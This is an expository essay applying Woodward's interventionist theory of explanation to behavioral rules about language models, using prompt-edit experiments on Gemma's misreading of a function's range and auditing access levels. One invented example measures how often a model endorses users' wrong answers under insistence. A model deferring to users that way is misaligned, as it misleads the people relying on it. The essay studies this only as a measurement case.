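# When a Rule About a Language Model's Behavior Explains and When It Only Describes

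## Rules about what a language model does, and what they are for

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, a document or a piece of code, it produces a response one fragment at a time. Its habits emerge from training on a very large body of writing, and developers do not program each response. People responsible for a model's behavior therefore learn much of what they know by watching it, and they summarize what they see in general statements, such as "the model agrees with users who state their own opinion first" or "the model makes this error when the variable names suggest a range". A statement of this kind is a behavioral rule, which links features of the model's input or situation to what the model does, without referring to the model's internals.

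A descriptive rule summarizes a model's observed behavior without showing what that behavior depends on. An explanatory rule does show this, more or less, so it can be used to predict what will happen when something changes. Philosophers of science have long disputed what separates the two kinds of generalization, mainly for fields such as biology and economics, where most generalizations have exceptions. The dispute matters in practice for language models because developers, regulators and outside testers rely on behavioral rules when they decide how far to trust a model.

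### Watching from outside

Many of the people who need such rules cannot look inside the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs for a system, submit them and analyze the outputs. White-box access adds full access to the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers set during training) and activations (the intermediate values it computes as it processes an input), and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access covers the many levels in between.

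*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluators often have only black-box access, though developers sometimes also let them read the model's written reasoning. Even this access is at the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the typical black-box investigator is a regulator or an incident-response team that arrives after something has gone wrong. Under that paper's scheme, such an investigator may lack even the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of the user's message. The investigator then has only inputs, outputs and whatever general statements connect them.

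### Why a rule is usually a claim about rates

A language model can give different outputs for the same input. At each step, the model assigns a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, then draws the next token in what *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice. The software adds the token to the text and repeats the process, so one unlikely draw early on can change the rest of the response.

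A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice of token is. If a token has score *z* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and at temperature 1 their probabilities are 80 and 20 percent, or odds of 4 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 16 to 1, which raises the more likely token's probability to about 94 percent. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token.

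Language models often give different responses to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where one would expect identical ones. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The differences arose because the server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round, the order slightly affects the sum, which can change the model's output when two tokens are almost equally likely. When the researchers rewrote the routines so that batch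 size no longer mattered, all 1,000 responses were the same. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes intentional randomness, which designers introduce by sampling, from implementation randomness, which remains even without sampling.

A single response shows only that the model can produce that response under the settings used. A rule worth relying on has to state roughly how often a behavior appears when inputs have a certain feature and the model runs at certain sampling settings. To estimate that rate, an investigator submits the same prompt many times and counts the responses that show the behavior.

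### A function that Gemma misdescribes

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, give an example in which the count is striking and the cause is not obvious at first sight. The prompt asked Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, to explain a 50-line animation script. The script contained this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
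}
```

`Math.random()` returns a number from 0 up to but not including 1. `randomNum(10, 2)` multiplies that number by 10, rounds down to get a whole number from 0 to 9, and adds 2, so the result ranges from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. This mistake is easy to make because a function with parameters `max` and `min` looks as though it should return something between them, but this one uses `max` as a multiplier and `min` as an offset.

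Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses at temperature 1.0, and a second model graded each one by answering the same yes-or-no question about the range. The error appeared in 26 of them. According to the investigation's report, Gemma typically traced each arithmetic step correctly and then stated a range that contradicted those steps.

Suppose an overseer has only these 30 responses. She might write the rule "Gemma misdescribes this function" or the rule "Gemma follows the parameter names instead of the arithmetic". Both rules fit everything she has seen, so rereading the responses wouldn't show her which is better. With either rule, she would forecast an error rate of about 87 percent on the same prompt.

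The two rules differ in what they imply about a prompt edit, a deliberate change to the input made to see whether the behavior changes. The investigators renamed the parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` and changed nothing else in the code. If Gemma follows the names, the error should largely disappear, because the new names suggest no range. It did, appearing in 1 of 30 responses. The rule that Gemma misdescribes this function doesn't predict that result, however "this function" is read. If the phrase covers the renamed version, which performs exactly the same computation, the rule implies that the error should continue at about its old rate, which is false. If it means only the original text, the rule doesn't apply to the renamed version.

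Samples of 30 are small. The standard 95 percent interval for the true rate is about 70 to 95 percent when the count is 26 in 30, and just under 1 to about 17 percent when it is 1 in 30. These intervals are far apart, so chance is not a plausible explanation of the drop. But for some of the other edits that Karvonen and colleagues report, a gap of ten or fifteen points may be due to chance.

| What the prompt contained | Responses with the error |
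|---|---|
| Original script, parameters `max` and `min` | 87% |
| Parameters `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Parameters `multiplier` and `offset` | 10% |
| Parameters `range` and `offset` | 20% |
| Parameters `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Parameters `a` and `min` | 17% |
| Parameters `max` and `offset` | 7% |
| Original function alone, without the script | 93% |
| Original names, plus a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
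| Original names, plus a request to find bugs | 43% |

The table supports the rule about names but also shows how rough it is. The pair `upper` and `lower` suggests limits almost as plainly as `max` and `min`, and it brings the error back in more than half of the responses. With `max` or `min` alone the error is rare, so a better rule would cite the two names together. The surrounding script is a background condition, meaning something the rule does not mention but that might affect whether it holds. Removing the script made no clear difference.

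The effect of asking Gemma to find bugs is harder to explain by the names. The investigator, itself a language model, used this request to test whether Gemma was avoiding mention of a bug in order to stay helpful. It marked that idea as refuted because the error rate was still 43 percent. That may be right, but the request roughly halved the error rate while the names stayed the same, so the names cannot be all that matters. Karvonen and colleagues treat the measured effects of edits as the evidence and do not treat the accompanying explanations as ground truth, since many are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

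### Cases nobody has run

A descriptive rule such as "Gemma misdescribes this function" is enough to predict what Gemma will do with the same script tomorrow, at the same settings. But overseers seldom need only that. They have to make oversight predictions, which are forecasts of behavior that someone will rely on to decide whether to release, restrict or monitor a model, and most of the cases that matter to that decision are untested. Casper and colleagues observe that there are too many possible inputs for anyone to understand a system completely from inputs and outputs alone, so evaluators must use heuristics to choose which inputs to test. Evaluators also have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside testers, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

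Suppose a firm wants Gemma to write documentation for its code. Knowing that Gemma gets `randomNum` wrong helps only if the firm uses that function. The rule about names suggests that a reviewer should look for functions whose parameter names suggest one thing while the body computes another, and that renaming the parameters first may help. However, every row of the table concerns one function, so extending the rule from `randomNum` to the firm's code is a prediction that the table does not test. The prediction is definite enough for the firm to check on a handful of its own functions.

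Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), writing in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* for political and social scientists who use language models in research, argue that findings in general should meet this standard. In their view, showing that a particular model can or cannot do something establishes a fact, but without careful thought about "why" and "under what conditions" that fact is not yet scientific knowledge, because other researchers can learn little from it about any other case. They draw on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that a scientific explanation of one fact must also explain a new one. The renaming result is such a new fact for the rule about names.

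Their discussion of failure fits the example even more closely. They argue that a single success is enough to demonstrate a potential capacity but that a single failure does not demonstrate incapacity, because a failure can have several causes. The task may be beyond all language models or only the one in use, training meant to make the model helpful and harmless may interfere, or the prompt may be poor. A researcher who mistakes a low-level failure for a fundamental one overinterprets it. Anyone who concluded from the first 30 responses that Gemma cannot work out the range of this function would have made that mistake, since Gemma got the range right about 97 percent of the time once the parameters were `a` and `b`.

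An overseer deciding whether to release a model may not need a scientific explanation of its behavior. If the model once gives usable instructions for a weapon, that may settle the decision, whatever the reason and however rare the conditions. This agrees with what Argyle and colleagues allow about single successes. But a single instance shows only that the model can do something. The overseer cannot work out from a list of observed instances how often the behavior will occur, with which users and after which safeguards. For that, she needs some idea of what the behavior depends on.

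### What would make a rule explanatory

An explanatory rule shows what behavior depends on, and there are three main ways to make this idea precise. On the interventionist view, set out in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward 2000), a rule explains if it correctly describes how the behavior would change under an intervention, roughly a change to the cited factor that affects the behavior only through that factor. On the predictive view, a rule explains to the extent that it helps people predict new cases correctly. *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (Douglas) makes a similar proposal, that explanation is a cognitive tool for generating new predictions. On the mechanistic view, a rule explains only if investigators can connect it to the internal parts and operations of the model that produce the behavior.

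The rule about parameter names does well on the renaming test by the predictive standard, and also by the interventionist standard if renaming changed nothing else important. It does not meet the mechanistic standard, and Karvonen and colleagues do not claim that it does. They use "explanation" to mean a claim about behavior that experiments on the input can test, not an account of the computation inside the model.

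## The interventionist view: a rule explains if it survives changes to its cause

Renaming `max` and `min` distinguished between two rules that had fit the first 30 responses equally well. The philosopher James Woodward built a general account of explanation around comparisons of this kind. On his view, a rule explains an outcome only if it correctly describes what would happen to that outcome if the factor it cites were different.

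### Explaining as answering "what if" questions

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, begins with a textbook problem. A long, straight wire carries an evenly spread electric charge, and a student asks why the electric field near it is as strong as it is. The textbook treats the wire as many short pieces, uses Coulomb's law to find what each piece contributes, and adds up the contributions. The result is

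E = λ / (2πε₀r)

where λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. Anyone who knows the charge and the distance can work out the strength of the field. But Woodward thinks the derivation explains for another reason, which is that it also gives the strength in circumstances other than the actual ones. Doubling the charge would double the field, and doubling the distance would halve it. The same method gives the field around a wire bent into a circle, or around a charged sphere. It shows too what makes no difference, such as whether the wire is copper or iron.

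He calls these what-if-things-had-been-different questions and holds that answering a range of them is both necessary and sufficient for explaining something. His account covers only causal explanation, mainly of outcomes that can recur. Behavioral rules concern such outcomes, since they describe how often a model does something.

### What counts as an intervention

There are many ways of making things different, and some of them would mislead. Suppose doctors want to know whether a drug helps patients recover. Let X be whether a patient gets the drug and Y whether the patient recovers. Woodward sets four conditions that a change must meet to count as an intervention on X for the purpose of testing a rule about Y:

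1. The intervention changes the value of X for the individual in question, and the change in X is due entirely to it. In the trial, the doctors' decision alone settles who takes the drug.
2. According to the rule, this change in X will change Y. If the rule is that the drug cures, it implies that an untreated patient would become more likely to recover on receiving it.
3. The intervention changes Y, if at all, only through X. If patients learn that they are getting the drug and improve out of hopefulness, the doctors' decision affects recovery by a second route.
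4. The intervention is not correlated with other causes of Y. This condition fails if the patients who get the drug were healthier to begin with.

The last two conditions allow causes on the path from X to Y. If the drug works by killing a bacterium, the doctors' decision will be correlated with the death of bacteria, but this doesn't invalidate the trial.

Woodward's 1997 list lacks the second condition. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, handle it with a separate term, "testing intervention", which applies only if the rule predicts a different outcome after the intervention. The term is useful for prompt edits because many edits change the factor a rule cites without changing what the rule predicts.

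A natural process can count as an intervention if it meets the conditions, even if no human is involved. Woodward even allows physically impossible interventions, as long as there is a definite answer to what would happen. But it must make sense to change X in one and the same individual. His example is a variable whose values are trout, kitten and raven. Nobody knows what it would mean to turn a particular raven into a kitten, so there are no interventions on that variable. Familiar claims like "Gemma makes things up because it is a language model" arguably have the same defect, because nobody can change whether Gemma is a language model and still have Gemma.

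The conditions are themselves stated in terms of causes, so they cannot define causation for someone who lacks the idea. Woodward accepts this but denies that the account is viciously circular. To judge whether a change to X is an intervention, an investigator has to know how the change came about and something about the other causes of Y, but not whether X causes Y, which is what she wants to find out.

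### Invariance, and why the barometer fails

A rule of the form Y = g(X) gives a value of Y for each value of X. The rule is invariant if it continues to hold under at least some testing interventions on X, which change X from x₀ to a value x₁ where g(x₁) differs from g(x₀). It holds under such an intervention if setting X to x₁ makes Y equal to g(x₁). Woodward does not require the rule to hold under all interventions. A rule that holds under no testing intervention may correctly describe a pattern in the data, but it does not explain Y.

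His standard example of such a rule concerns a barometer. Changes in air pressure cause both storms and changes in the barometer's reading, but the reading has no effect on the storms. A falling reading is therefore an excellent sign of a storm. To test whether the reading also causes the storm, someone has to change the reading without changing the air pressure. Lowering the pressure would lower the reading and bring on a storm, but it violates the third condition, because air pressure affects storms directly. Woodward proposes letting a random number generator choose a high or low reading, then moving the dial there and nailing it in place. The reading then no longer depends on the pressure, while storms occur as before, so the rule linking the reading to storms breaks down.

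"If the reading were falling, a storm would occur" is still true if it means that one could reasonably infer a storm from a falling reading. Woodward calls this a passive counterfactual. The sentence is false if it means that lowering the reading by an intervention would result in a storm, which he calls an active counterfactual. On his account, only active counterfactuals matter to explanation.

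More observation would not necessarily help, because several causal arrangements can produce the same statistical pattern, as Woodward points out in *Explanation*, a survey of theories of explanation. Once the air pressure is known, the barometer reading gives no further information about storms. That would also be true if the barometer somehow drove the air pressure, which in turn drove the storms. Nailing the dial in place would distinguish the two cases, because it would change the weather only if the barometer drove the air pressure.

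Behavioral rules can go wrong in the same way. Suppose hurried programmers tend to indent carelessly and to choose misleading parameter names, and only the names cause Gemma's errors. Careless indentation would then predict those errors across a large collection of scripts, and an overseer could use it to decide which answers to double-check. But if she fixed the indentation, Gemma would still make the same errors.

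Woodward requires an explanatory rule to hold when the factor it cites changes. Holding while unrelated things change is not enough, because almost any true statement holds under some changes in background conditions. "All the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes" would have stayed true whatever the position of Mars or the leadership of China. But it fails Woodward's requirement, because dropping a penny into the pocket would not have turned the penny into a dime.

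### Why the account does without laws

On the older view, an explanation must cite a law of nature. The best-known version is Carl Hempel's model, in which explaining an outcome means deducing it from laws and particular circumstances. Woodward and Hitchcock (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part I*, observe that few philosophers still accept the model as Hempel first stated it, but that even prominent critics continue to give laws a central role. A law is usually understood to have no exceptions, apply widely and refer to no particular object or place. No rule about Gemma comes close to meeting these conditions, so if explanations required laws of that kind, every behavioral rule would be merely descriptive.

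Woodward argues that citing a law is neither sufficient nor necessary for explanation. It is not sufficient because some laws do not relate changes in one thing to changes in another. "No material object can accelerate from below the speed of light to above it" rules something out, but it does not identify a change that would produce a different result. Wesley Salmon's example of the birth control pills is similar. All men who regularly take the pills fail to get pregnant, and Mr. Jones regularly takes them, so he will not get pregnant. The deduction is valid and the general premise is true, but the pills do not explain why Mr. Jones does not get pregnant, because he would not get pregnant without them either.

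To show that laws are not necessary, Woodward uses an equation for the height of a plant:

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

Here X₁ is the amount of water, X₂ is the amount of fertilizer and U stands for everything unmeasured. The equation is not a law, because it fails if someone floods the plant or heats it to 1,000°C. But if, for moderate amounts, an extra liter of water does add about a₁ to the height, the equation shows what the height depends on and by how much. In Woodward's view, that makes it explanatory. Hitchcock and Woodward add that the rule can have exceptions, since there may be other systems of the same type in which X has the stated value and Y does not.

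The physical sciences work in much the same way. The ideal gas law fails at very high pressures, and Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism fail at scales where quantum effects matter. Nineteenth-century physicists explained a great deal with Maxwell's equations without knowing where the equations would fail. They needed to know only that the case in front of them lay within the range where the equations hold, not exactly where that range ends. This is helpful for studying language models, because nobody can list the conditions under which a rule about a model fails. But an overseer still needs some reason to think that a new case lies inside the range.

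A rule that covers few systems can also explain, as long as it holds when its factor changes. Woodward considers a formula for the pull of one particular sort of spring. Even if the universe contained only one such spring, the formula would explain its pull, provided that stretching the spring changed the pull as the formula predicts. Likewise, a rule that applies only to Gemma-3-27B can explain what that model does, though the rule may not hold for other models.

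Woodward thinks the traditional test for telling laws from accidental truths, whether they support counterfactuals, is too easy to pass to replace invariance. He describes a museum whose policy is to hang all its paintings by Sisley in room 18. When a visitor in room 17 asks whether a certain picture is a Sisley, a guide can reasonably use the rule to reply that if it were, it would be in room 18. But if someone carried a Sisley into room 17, it would not then be in room 18. Like the barometer rule, the museum's rule supports a passive counterfactual but fails the active one. Invariance also comes in degrees, unlike lawhood in the traditional sense.

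### The same test for random outputs

The formula Y = g(X) gives a single value of Y for each value of X. A rule about a language model usually states a rate, so g has to give a probability instead. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes two such probabilities. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X happens to have the value x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when an intervention sets X to x.

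Invented numbers for the barometer show how far apart they can be. Suppose the air pressure falls on 20 percent of days, the barometer tracks it perfectly, and storms follow on 90 percent of the days when it falls and 5 percent of the others. Then P(storm | reading falls) is 0.90. Nailing the dial to a low reading leaves the pressure alone, so

P(storm | do(reading falls)) = 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22.

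Nailing the dial to a high reading also gives 0.22. The reading is strong evidence about the weather but does not affect it.

A rule about rates is invariant, then, if P(Y | do(X = x)) takes approximately the values the rule gives for at least some x₀ and x₁ where those values differ. In a footnote to the 1997 paper, Woodward tentatively suggests a further requirement. If A is a probabilistic cause of B, the probability of B should be the same under different interventions that bring about A, and likewise under different interventions that prevent A. This modifies a proposal by the philosophers Michael Redhead and David Papineau that the probability of B given A should be the same however A comes about. Their version is too strict because some ways of bringing about A also affect B by another route. For prompt edits, Woodward's requirement means that two equally good ways of changing the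 same feature should give about the same rate.

### Applying the test to the parameter names

In the Gemma example, let X be 1 if the two parameter names together suggest the limits of a range and 0 otherwise. Let Y be 1 if a response misstates the range of `randomNum` and 0 otherwise. Under the rule about names, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is high and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) is low.

There are no testing interventions for the rival rule, "Gemma misdescribes this function", because it mentions nothing whose value could be changed to produce a different result. The same is true of the law about the speed of light.

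Some of the renamings that Karvonen and colleagues measured test the rule about names more directly than others. The table shows how far the error rate fell from the original 87 percent after each renaming.

| New parameter names | Value of X | Testing intervention? | Fall in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a`, `b` | 0 | Yes | 83 points |
| `multiplier`, `offset` | 0 | Yes, with a reservation | 77 points |
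| `upper`, `lower` | Still 1 | No | 30 points |
| `range`, `offset` | Unclear | Unclear | 67 points |
| `a`, `min` | Unclear | Unclear | 70 points |
| `max`, `offset` | Unclear | Unclear | 80 points |

Renaming the parameters to `a` and `b`, which the rule predicts will make errors rare, comes close to meeting all four conditions. The investigator chose the names, so her edit caused the change in X. The new names don't describe what the function does, so it is hard to see how they could help Gemma except by removing the suggestion of a range. The rest of the script and the sampling settings stayed the same, so no other cause changed along with the names. The investigator could also run the same model on both versions of the prompt, whereas the doctors cannot both give a patient the drug and withhold it.

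The reservation about `multiplier` and `offset` concerns the third condition. Those names remove the suggestion of a range, but they also show how the function uses each number, and some of the improvement might come from that hint. This matters little here, because `a` and `b` give no hint and worked at least as well. In general it matters a great deal, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that it is often difficult to design an edit that isolates the supposed cause.

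The pair `upper` and `lower` bears on Woodward's further requirement, although it is not a testing intervention, since the rule predicts frequent errors both before and after the change. Under that requirement, two pairs of names that both suggest limits should give about the same error rate, but `max` and `min` gave 87 percent and `upper` and `lower` gave 57. With 30 responses each, chance could produce a gap that wide only about one time in a hundred. So X is too crude. Some pairs seem to suggest a range more strongly than others, or the words `max` and `min` have an effect of their own. The two neutral pairs fit the requirement better, because their error rates of 3 and 10 percent are compatible with a single underlying rate.

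The rule as stated gives no clear prediction for the last three pairs. For example, it is unclear whether `min` alone suggests the limits of a range. An overseer has to settle such questions before she sees the results, because afterward she can always assign X whatever value makes the rule fit.

The rule would have been in doubt if the error had stayed about as common with `a` and `b` as it was with `max` and `min`. When Karvonen and colleagues turn their experiments into test questions, they count a claim that an edit changes a behavior as true if the edit moved the behavior's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it moved the rate by no more than 15. If 24 of the 30 responses with `a` and `b` had contained the error, the rate would have fallen by about 7 points, and the claim that this renaming matters would have been false by their standard.

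Strictly, one such failure would not have shown that the rule lacks invariance, because Woodward's definition requires only that the rule hold under some interventions, and another pair of names might have worked. Hitchcock and Woodward suggest a stricter condition, that an explanatory rule should hold under all testing interventions that move the factor to values near its actual one. A rule then cannot qualify by being right at a few scattered points. Parameter names do not lie on a scale, so "near" needs some interpretation, but it could sensibly cover the ordinary replacements a programmer might have chosen. On that reading, a failure with `a` and `b` would have been strong evidence against the rule, and a further failure with `multiplier` and `offset` would have refuted it for practical purposes.

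### Do the counterfactuals need laws after all?

Woodward's account relies on claims about what would happen under interventions, including many that nobody will ever carry out. Something has to make those claims true. An experiment can provide evidence for such a claim, but "renaming the parameters would remove the error" was presumably true before anyone renamed them. A natural suggestion is that laws make these claims true, in which case the account still depends on laws, even though it doesn't mention them. Stathis Psillos makes this criticism in *Causal Explanation and Manipulation* (2007).

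Woodward gives a partial answer in his 2000 paper, in reply to a referee with a related worry. The referee thought that watching Y under interventions on X is a good way to find out whether X causes Y, but does not capture what causing is. Woodward replies that this would be a fair complaint if someone had an independent and informative account of what causing is, and he doubts that anyone does. In his view, for X to cause Y just is for Y to change under a suitable intervention on X. He also says that he is not trying to reduce counterfactuals to something else, and that their truth depends partly on further causal facts.

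An interventionist can grant that laws sometimes underlie a rule and still deny that they are what makes the rule explanatory. Hempel defended his own model against a simple case in which someone's knee bumps a desk and an inkwell falls over. He argued that anyone who says the bump caused the fall is implicitly asserting that some law connects the two events. Critics replied that people understand and use such explanations without having the concept of a law. They learn from this one that the inkwell would have stayed upright if the knee had not hit the desk.

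This seems right about what an explanation has to contain, but it does not say what makes an untested counterfactual true, and to that extent the objection stands. For language models, the answer is fairly concrete. The model's weights and sampling settings determine how probable each response is for any prompt, including prompts nobody has submitted, apart from small rounding effects. So there is a fact about what Gemma would do with `low` and `high` as parameter names, whether or not anyone calls the weights a law, and an overseer can usually find it out by running the prompt. But the objection does show that this fact depends on the model's internals, and advocates of mechanisms will ask why a rule that leaves those internals out should count as explanatory.

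### How much does one changed prompt explain?

A popular way to explain a machine's decision is to name a small change that would have reversed it. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) raises a difficulty with this method. In the paper's example, a bank's system refuses a loan to Mr. Jones, a 45-year-old graduate who earns $32,000. The bank tells him the system would have approved it if he had earned $35,000.

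The statement may be true and still leave him with little understanding. Perhaps income has no effect until it reaches $35,000. Perhaps $34,000 would be enough if he also enrolled in an MBA program. A single instance does not show how much each factor matters, what form its effect takes or how the factors combine. White and d'Avila Garcez say that physicists would not accept a list of such instances in place of the equation that governs them.

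They endorse Woodward's account and are criticizing only a practice. His definition of an explanation already includes a general rule relating changes in X to changes in Y, and the rule implies the instances. Their method, CLEAR, supplies both the rule and the instances for a single prediction. In one example, a neural network gives a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000. CLEAR fits an equation to the network's behavior on similar inputs, and the equation implies that changing the person's status to married would raise the probability to 0.61. The network itself gives 0.57 for the changed input. The difference of 0.04 is a measure of how far to trust the equation for similar inputs.

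Another case that Karvonen and colleagues report shows why the warning matters for language models. A model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline when the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted", but the story stayed a comedy when the researchers changed the phrase to "I love being accepted". This comparison doesn't show whether any mention of addiction would darken a story, whether "hooked" has this effect only in talk about acceptance, or whether the model was reacting to something else in the sentence. An overseer who knew only these two prompts could therefore predict very little about how the model would respond to another one.

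The additional edits to the parameter names do reveal an interaction that the renaming to `a` and `b` would have hidden. The error rate is 3 percent with `a` and `b`, 17 percent when `min` is the only suggestive name, and 7 percent when `max` is the only one. If the two effects simply added up, both names together would produce errors in about 21 percent of responses, but the actual figure is 87 percent. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because the pair with `max` has `offset` in place of `b`, but the discrepancy is too large for that to matter much. White and d'Avila Garcez say that a single instance leaves out this kind of fact.

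They may ask for too much in the other direction. They describe the general rule as an equation that includes a complete set of the outcome's direct causes, and nobody could write one for the ways in which a 50-line script affects Gemma. Woodward's plant equation covers only two causes and leaves the rest to an error term. He also accepts "the short circuit caused the fire" as an explanation, even without an equation, because it implies that there would have been no fire without the short circuit. By that standard, a single successful prompt edit explains something about the response it changed. To support the general rule about parameter names, we need the other edits too.

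## How far and how steadily a rule holds

A rule passes the interventionist test if it holds under at least some changes to the factor it cites, but rules that pass can differ greatly in quality. Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, describes "both a continuum and a threshold". Above the threshold, how well a rule explains depends on how many changes it holds under and how important those changes are.

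A rule can hold in many places without explaining anything. For example, every region of space has background radiation at about 2.7 kelvin. The regions have the same temperature because conditions in the very early universe fixed it for all of them, so heating one region would not change the others. Woodward uses this example against the philosopher Sandra Mitchell, who proposed ranking generalizations on a single scale by how stable the conditions they depend on are across space and time. The radiation rule ranks near the top of her scale, and "all the coins in Goodman's pockets are copper" also has a place on it, but Woodward thinks neither explains anything.

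### Factor values and background conditions

The formula for a spring, F = −kX, gives a pull proportional to the stretch, X. If X is too large, the formula fails and the spring may break. Extreme heat can also make the formula fail, even if the spring never stretches beyond its usual length, and temperature is not a variable in the formula.

Behavioral rules can fail in the same two ways, so an overseer needs to ask which values of the cited factor a rule holds for and which background conditions it holds under. The two answers are independent, since a rule may hold for every value of its factor under one system prompt and for none under another.

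A single definition can cover both. Let g(x) be the rate of the behavior that the rule predicts when its factor has the value x. Let R(x, b) be the rate that an investigator observes after an intervention sets the factor to x in background b, and let ε be the largest error that she will tolerate. The rule's range of validity is the set of pairs

V = { (x, b) : |R(x, b) − g(x)| ≤ ε }

that is, all combinations of factor value and background in which the prediction is off by no more than ε. To pass Woodward's threshold, a rule needs at least two pairs in V that share a background and for which it predicts different rates.

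Under one rule, Gemma misstates the range of `randomNum` in 87 percent of responses when the parameter names suggest limits and in 3 percent when they don't, with a tolerance of 10 points. Two pairs of background and names, both from the original script, are within the rule's range, but only because the rule took its figures from them. Removing the script while keeping the original names gave 93 percent, so that pair is within the rule's range too. Adding a comment about the parameters (73 percent) or a request to find bugs (43 percent) gave results outside the tolerance. All three altered backgrounds kept the names `max` and `min`, so the figures don't show whether renaming the parameters would still remove the error once the script is gone. An unchanged error rate shows that the behavior persists in a new background, but testing whether the rule persists requires changing the names there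 as well.

### An invented example

Suppose an overseer studies how often a model endorses a wrong answer that a user has proposed. The factor she varies is the user's manner, which can be tentative, plain or insistent. She tries each manner in four backgrounds and compares the results with two rules. All the numbers are invented, and she has sampled so many responses that chance doesn't affect the results.

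| User's manner | No system prompt | Tutoring system prompt | Long earlier conversation | Second AI agent present | Rule A predicts | Rule B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tentative | 10% | 8% | 12% | 22% | 25% | 10% |
| Plain | 20% | 18% | 22% | 33% | 35% | 20% |
| Insistent | 58% | 55% | 68% | 78% | 70% | 30% |

Rule A is more accurate on average, with an error of 11 points compared with about 14 for rule B. But if a rule holds when it is within 10 points, A holds in only four of the twelve pairs: the three with a second agent, and insistent users after a long conversation. B holds in six, which are tentative and plain users in each of the other three backgrounds. B's average error is larger because it misses by 25 to 48 points whenever the user insists, while A is moderately wrong in most pairs but never by more than 17 points.

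Which rule has the wider range therefore depends on the tolerance. At 20 points, A holds in all twelve pairs and B in eight. The tolerance also determines how many responses the overseer needs to sample. Thirty per pair would be far too few for a tolerance of 10 points. Keeping the chance error within about 5 points takes nearly 400 responses per pair when the rate is close to one half, or more than 4,600 for the whole table.

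Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2017), in *Stability, breadth and guidance*, point out that two causes can be equally strong on average across a population even if one works in every part of it and the other works strongly in some parts and not at all in others. They cite evidence that people find the steadier relationship more explanatory.

### Explanatory depth

Hitchcock and Woodward call an explanation deeper when its rule is more invariant, and they list seven ways one rule can surpass another. The simplest are being more accurate over the same values of the factor and holding over more of its values.

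Whether a rule holds can also depend on how someone changes the factor. The equation that relates a plant's height to its total water fails if all the water arrives on the last day of the growing season. Total water affects height, but it is too coarse a variable. A rule that used the amount for each week would predict height better. The rule about parameter names also needs a finer variable, as the results for `upper` and `lower` showed.

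They think perhaps the most fundamental way to improve a rule is to include a background condition in it. Galileo's law gives the time an object takes to fall from a given height near the Earth's surface. It fails on Mars and for heights that are large compared with the Earth's radius. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius, so they still hold when those change.

A rule that is less sensitive to background conditions seems deeper, even though surviving changes in those conditions does not make a rule explanatory. Hitchcock and Woodward argue that it seems deeper because, in the cases that matter, it already includes the variables on which the outcome depends.

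In the invented example, the overseer could add a second factor, the presence of another agent. Her new rule might predict 10, 20 and 60 percent without the agent and 25, 35 and 75 percent with it. It would hold in all twelve pairs, with an average error under 3 points. But she chose those figures after seeing the results, so she would need to test the rule on a fifth background to find out whether it is deeper or just fits the table.

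A deeper theory can also be less accurate. A physiological theory of plant growth would show how height depends on many more variables, but for one field it might predict less accurately than the simple equation. Hitchcock and Woodward consider this common in biology and the social sciences, where rules built directly from local data can predict local cases better than deeper theories do. An overseer who cares about one product may reasonably prefer the local rule.

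### Breadth and guidance

Blanchard and colleagues argue that philosophers have used the word "stability" for two different merits. One is breadth. A rule is broader than another if it holds in all the background conditions where the other does, and in some others too. If a gene makes people take risks, for example, "this gene causes risk-taking" is broader than "this gene causes bungee-jumping," which is true only where carriers can afford the sport and live near a place that offers it.

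The other merit, guidance, means stating the conditions a rule needs. High cholesterol causes heart disease, but only if the cholesterol is low-density. "High low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" is no broader than "high cholesterol causes heart disease", since both hold for exactly the same patients, but it is better because a doctor can use it to identify those patients.

On their reading, Hitchcock and Woodward's account of depth counts guidance but not breadth. Pregnancy and smoking can each cause a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs, by causing a blood clot. "Clots cause embolisms" is therefore broader than "pregnancy causes embolisms". But the two rules cover different what-if questions, one about having no clot and one about not being pregnant, so counting questions gives no reason to call either rule deeper. This seems a fair objection to an account that measures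 depth only by what-if questions. The definition of V avoids it by counting backgrounds as well as factor values.

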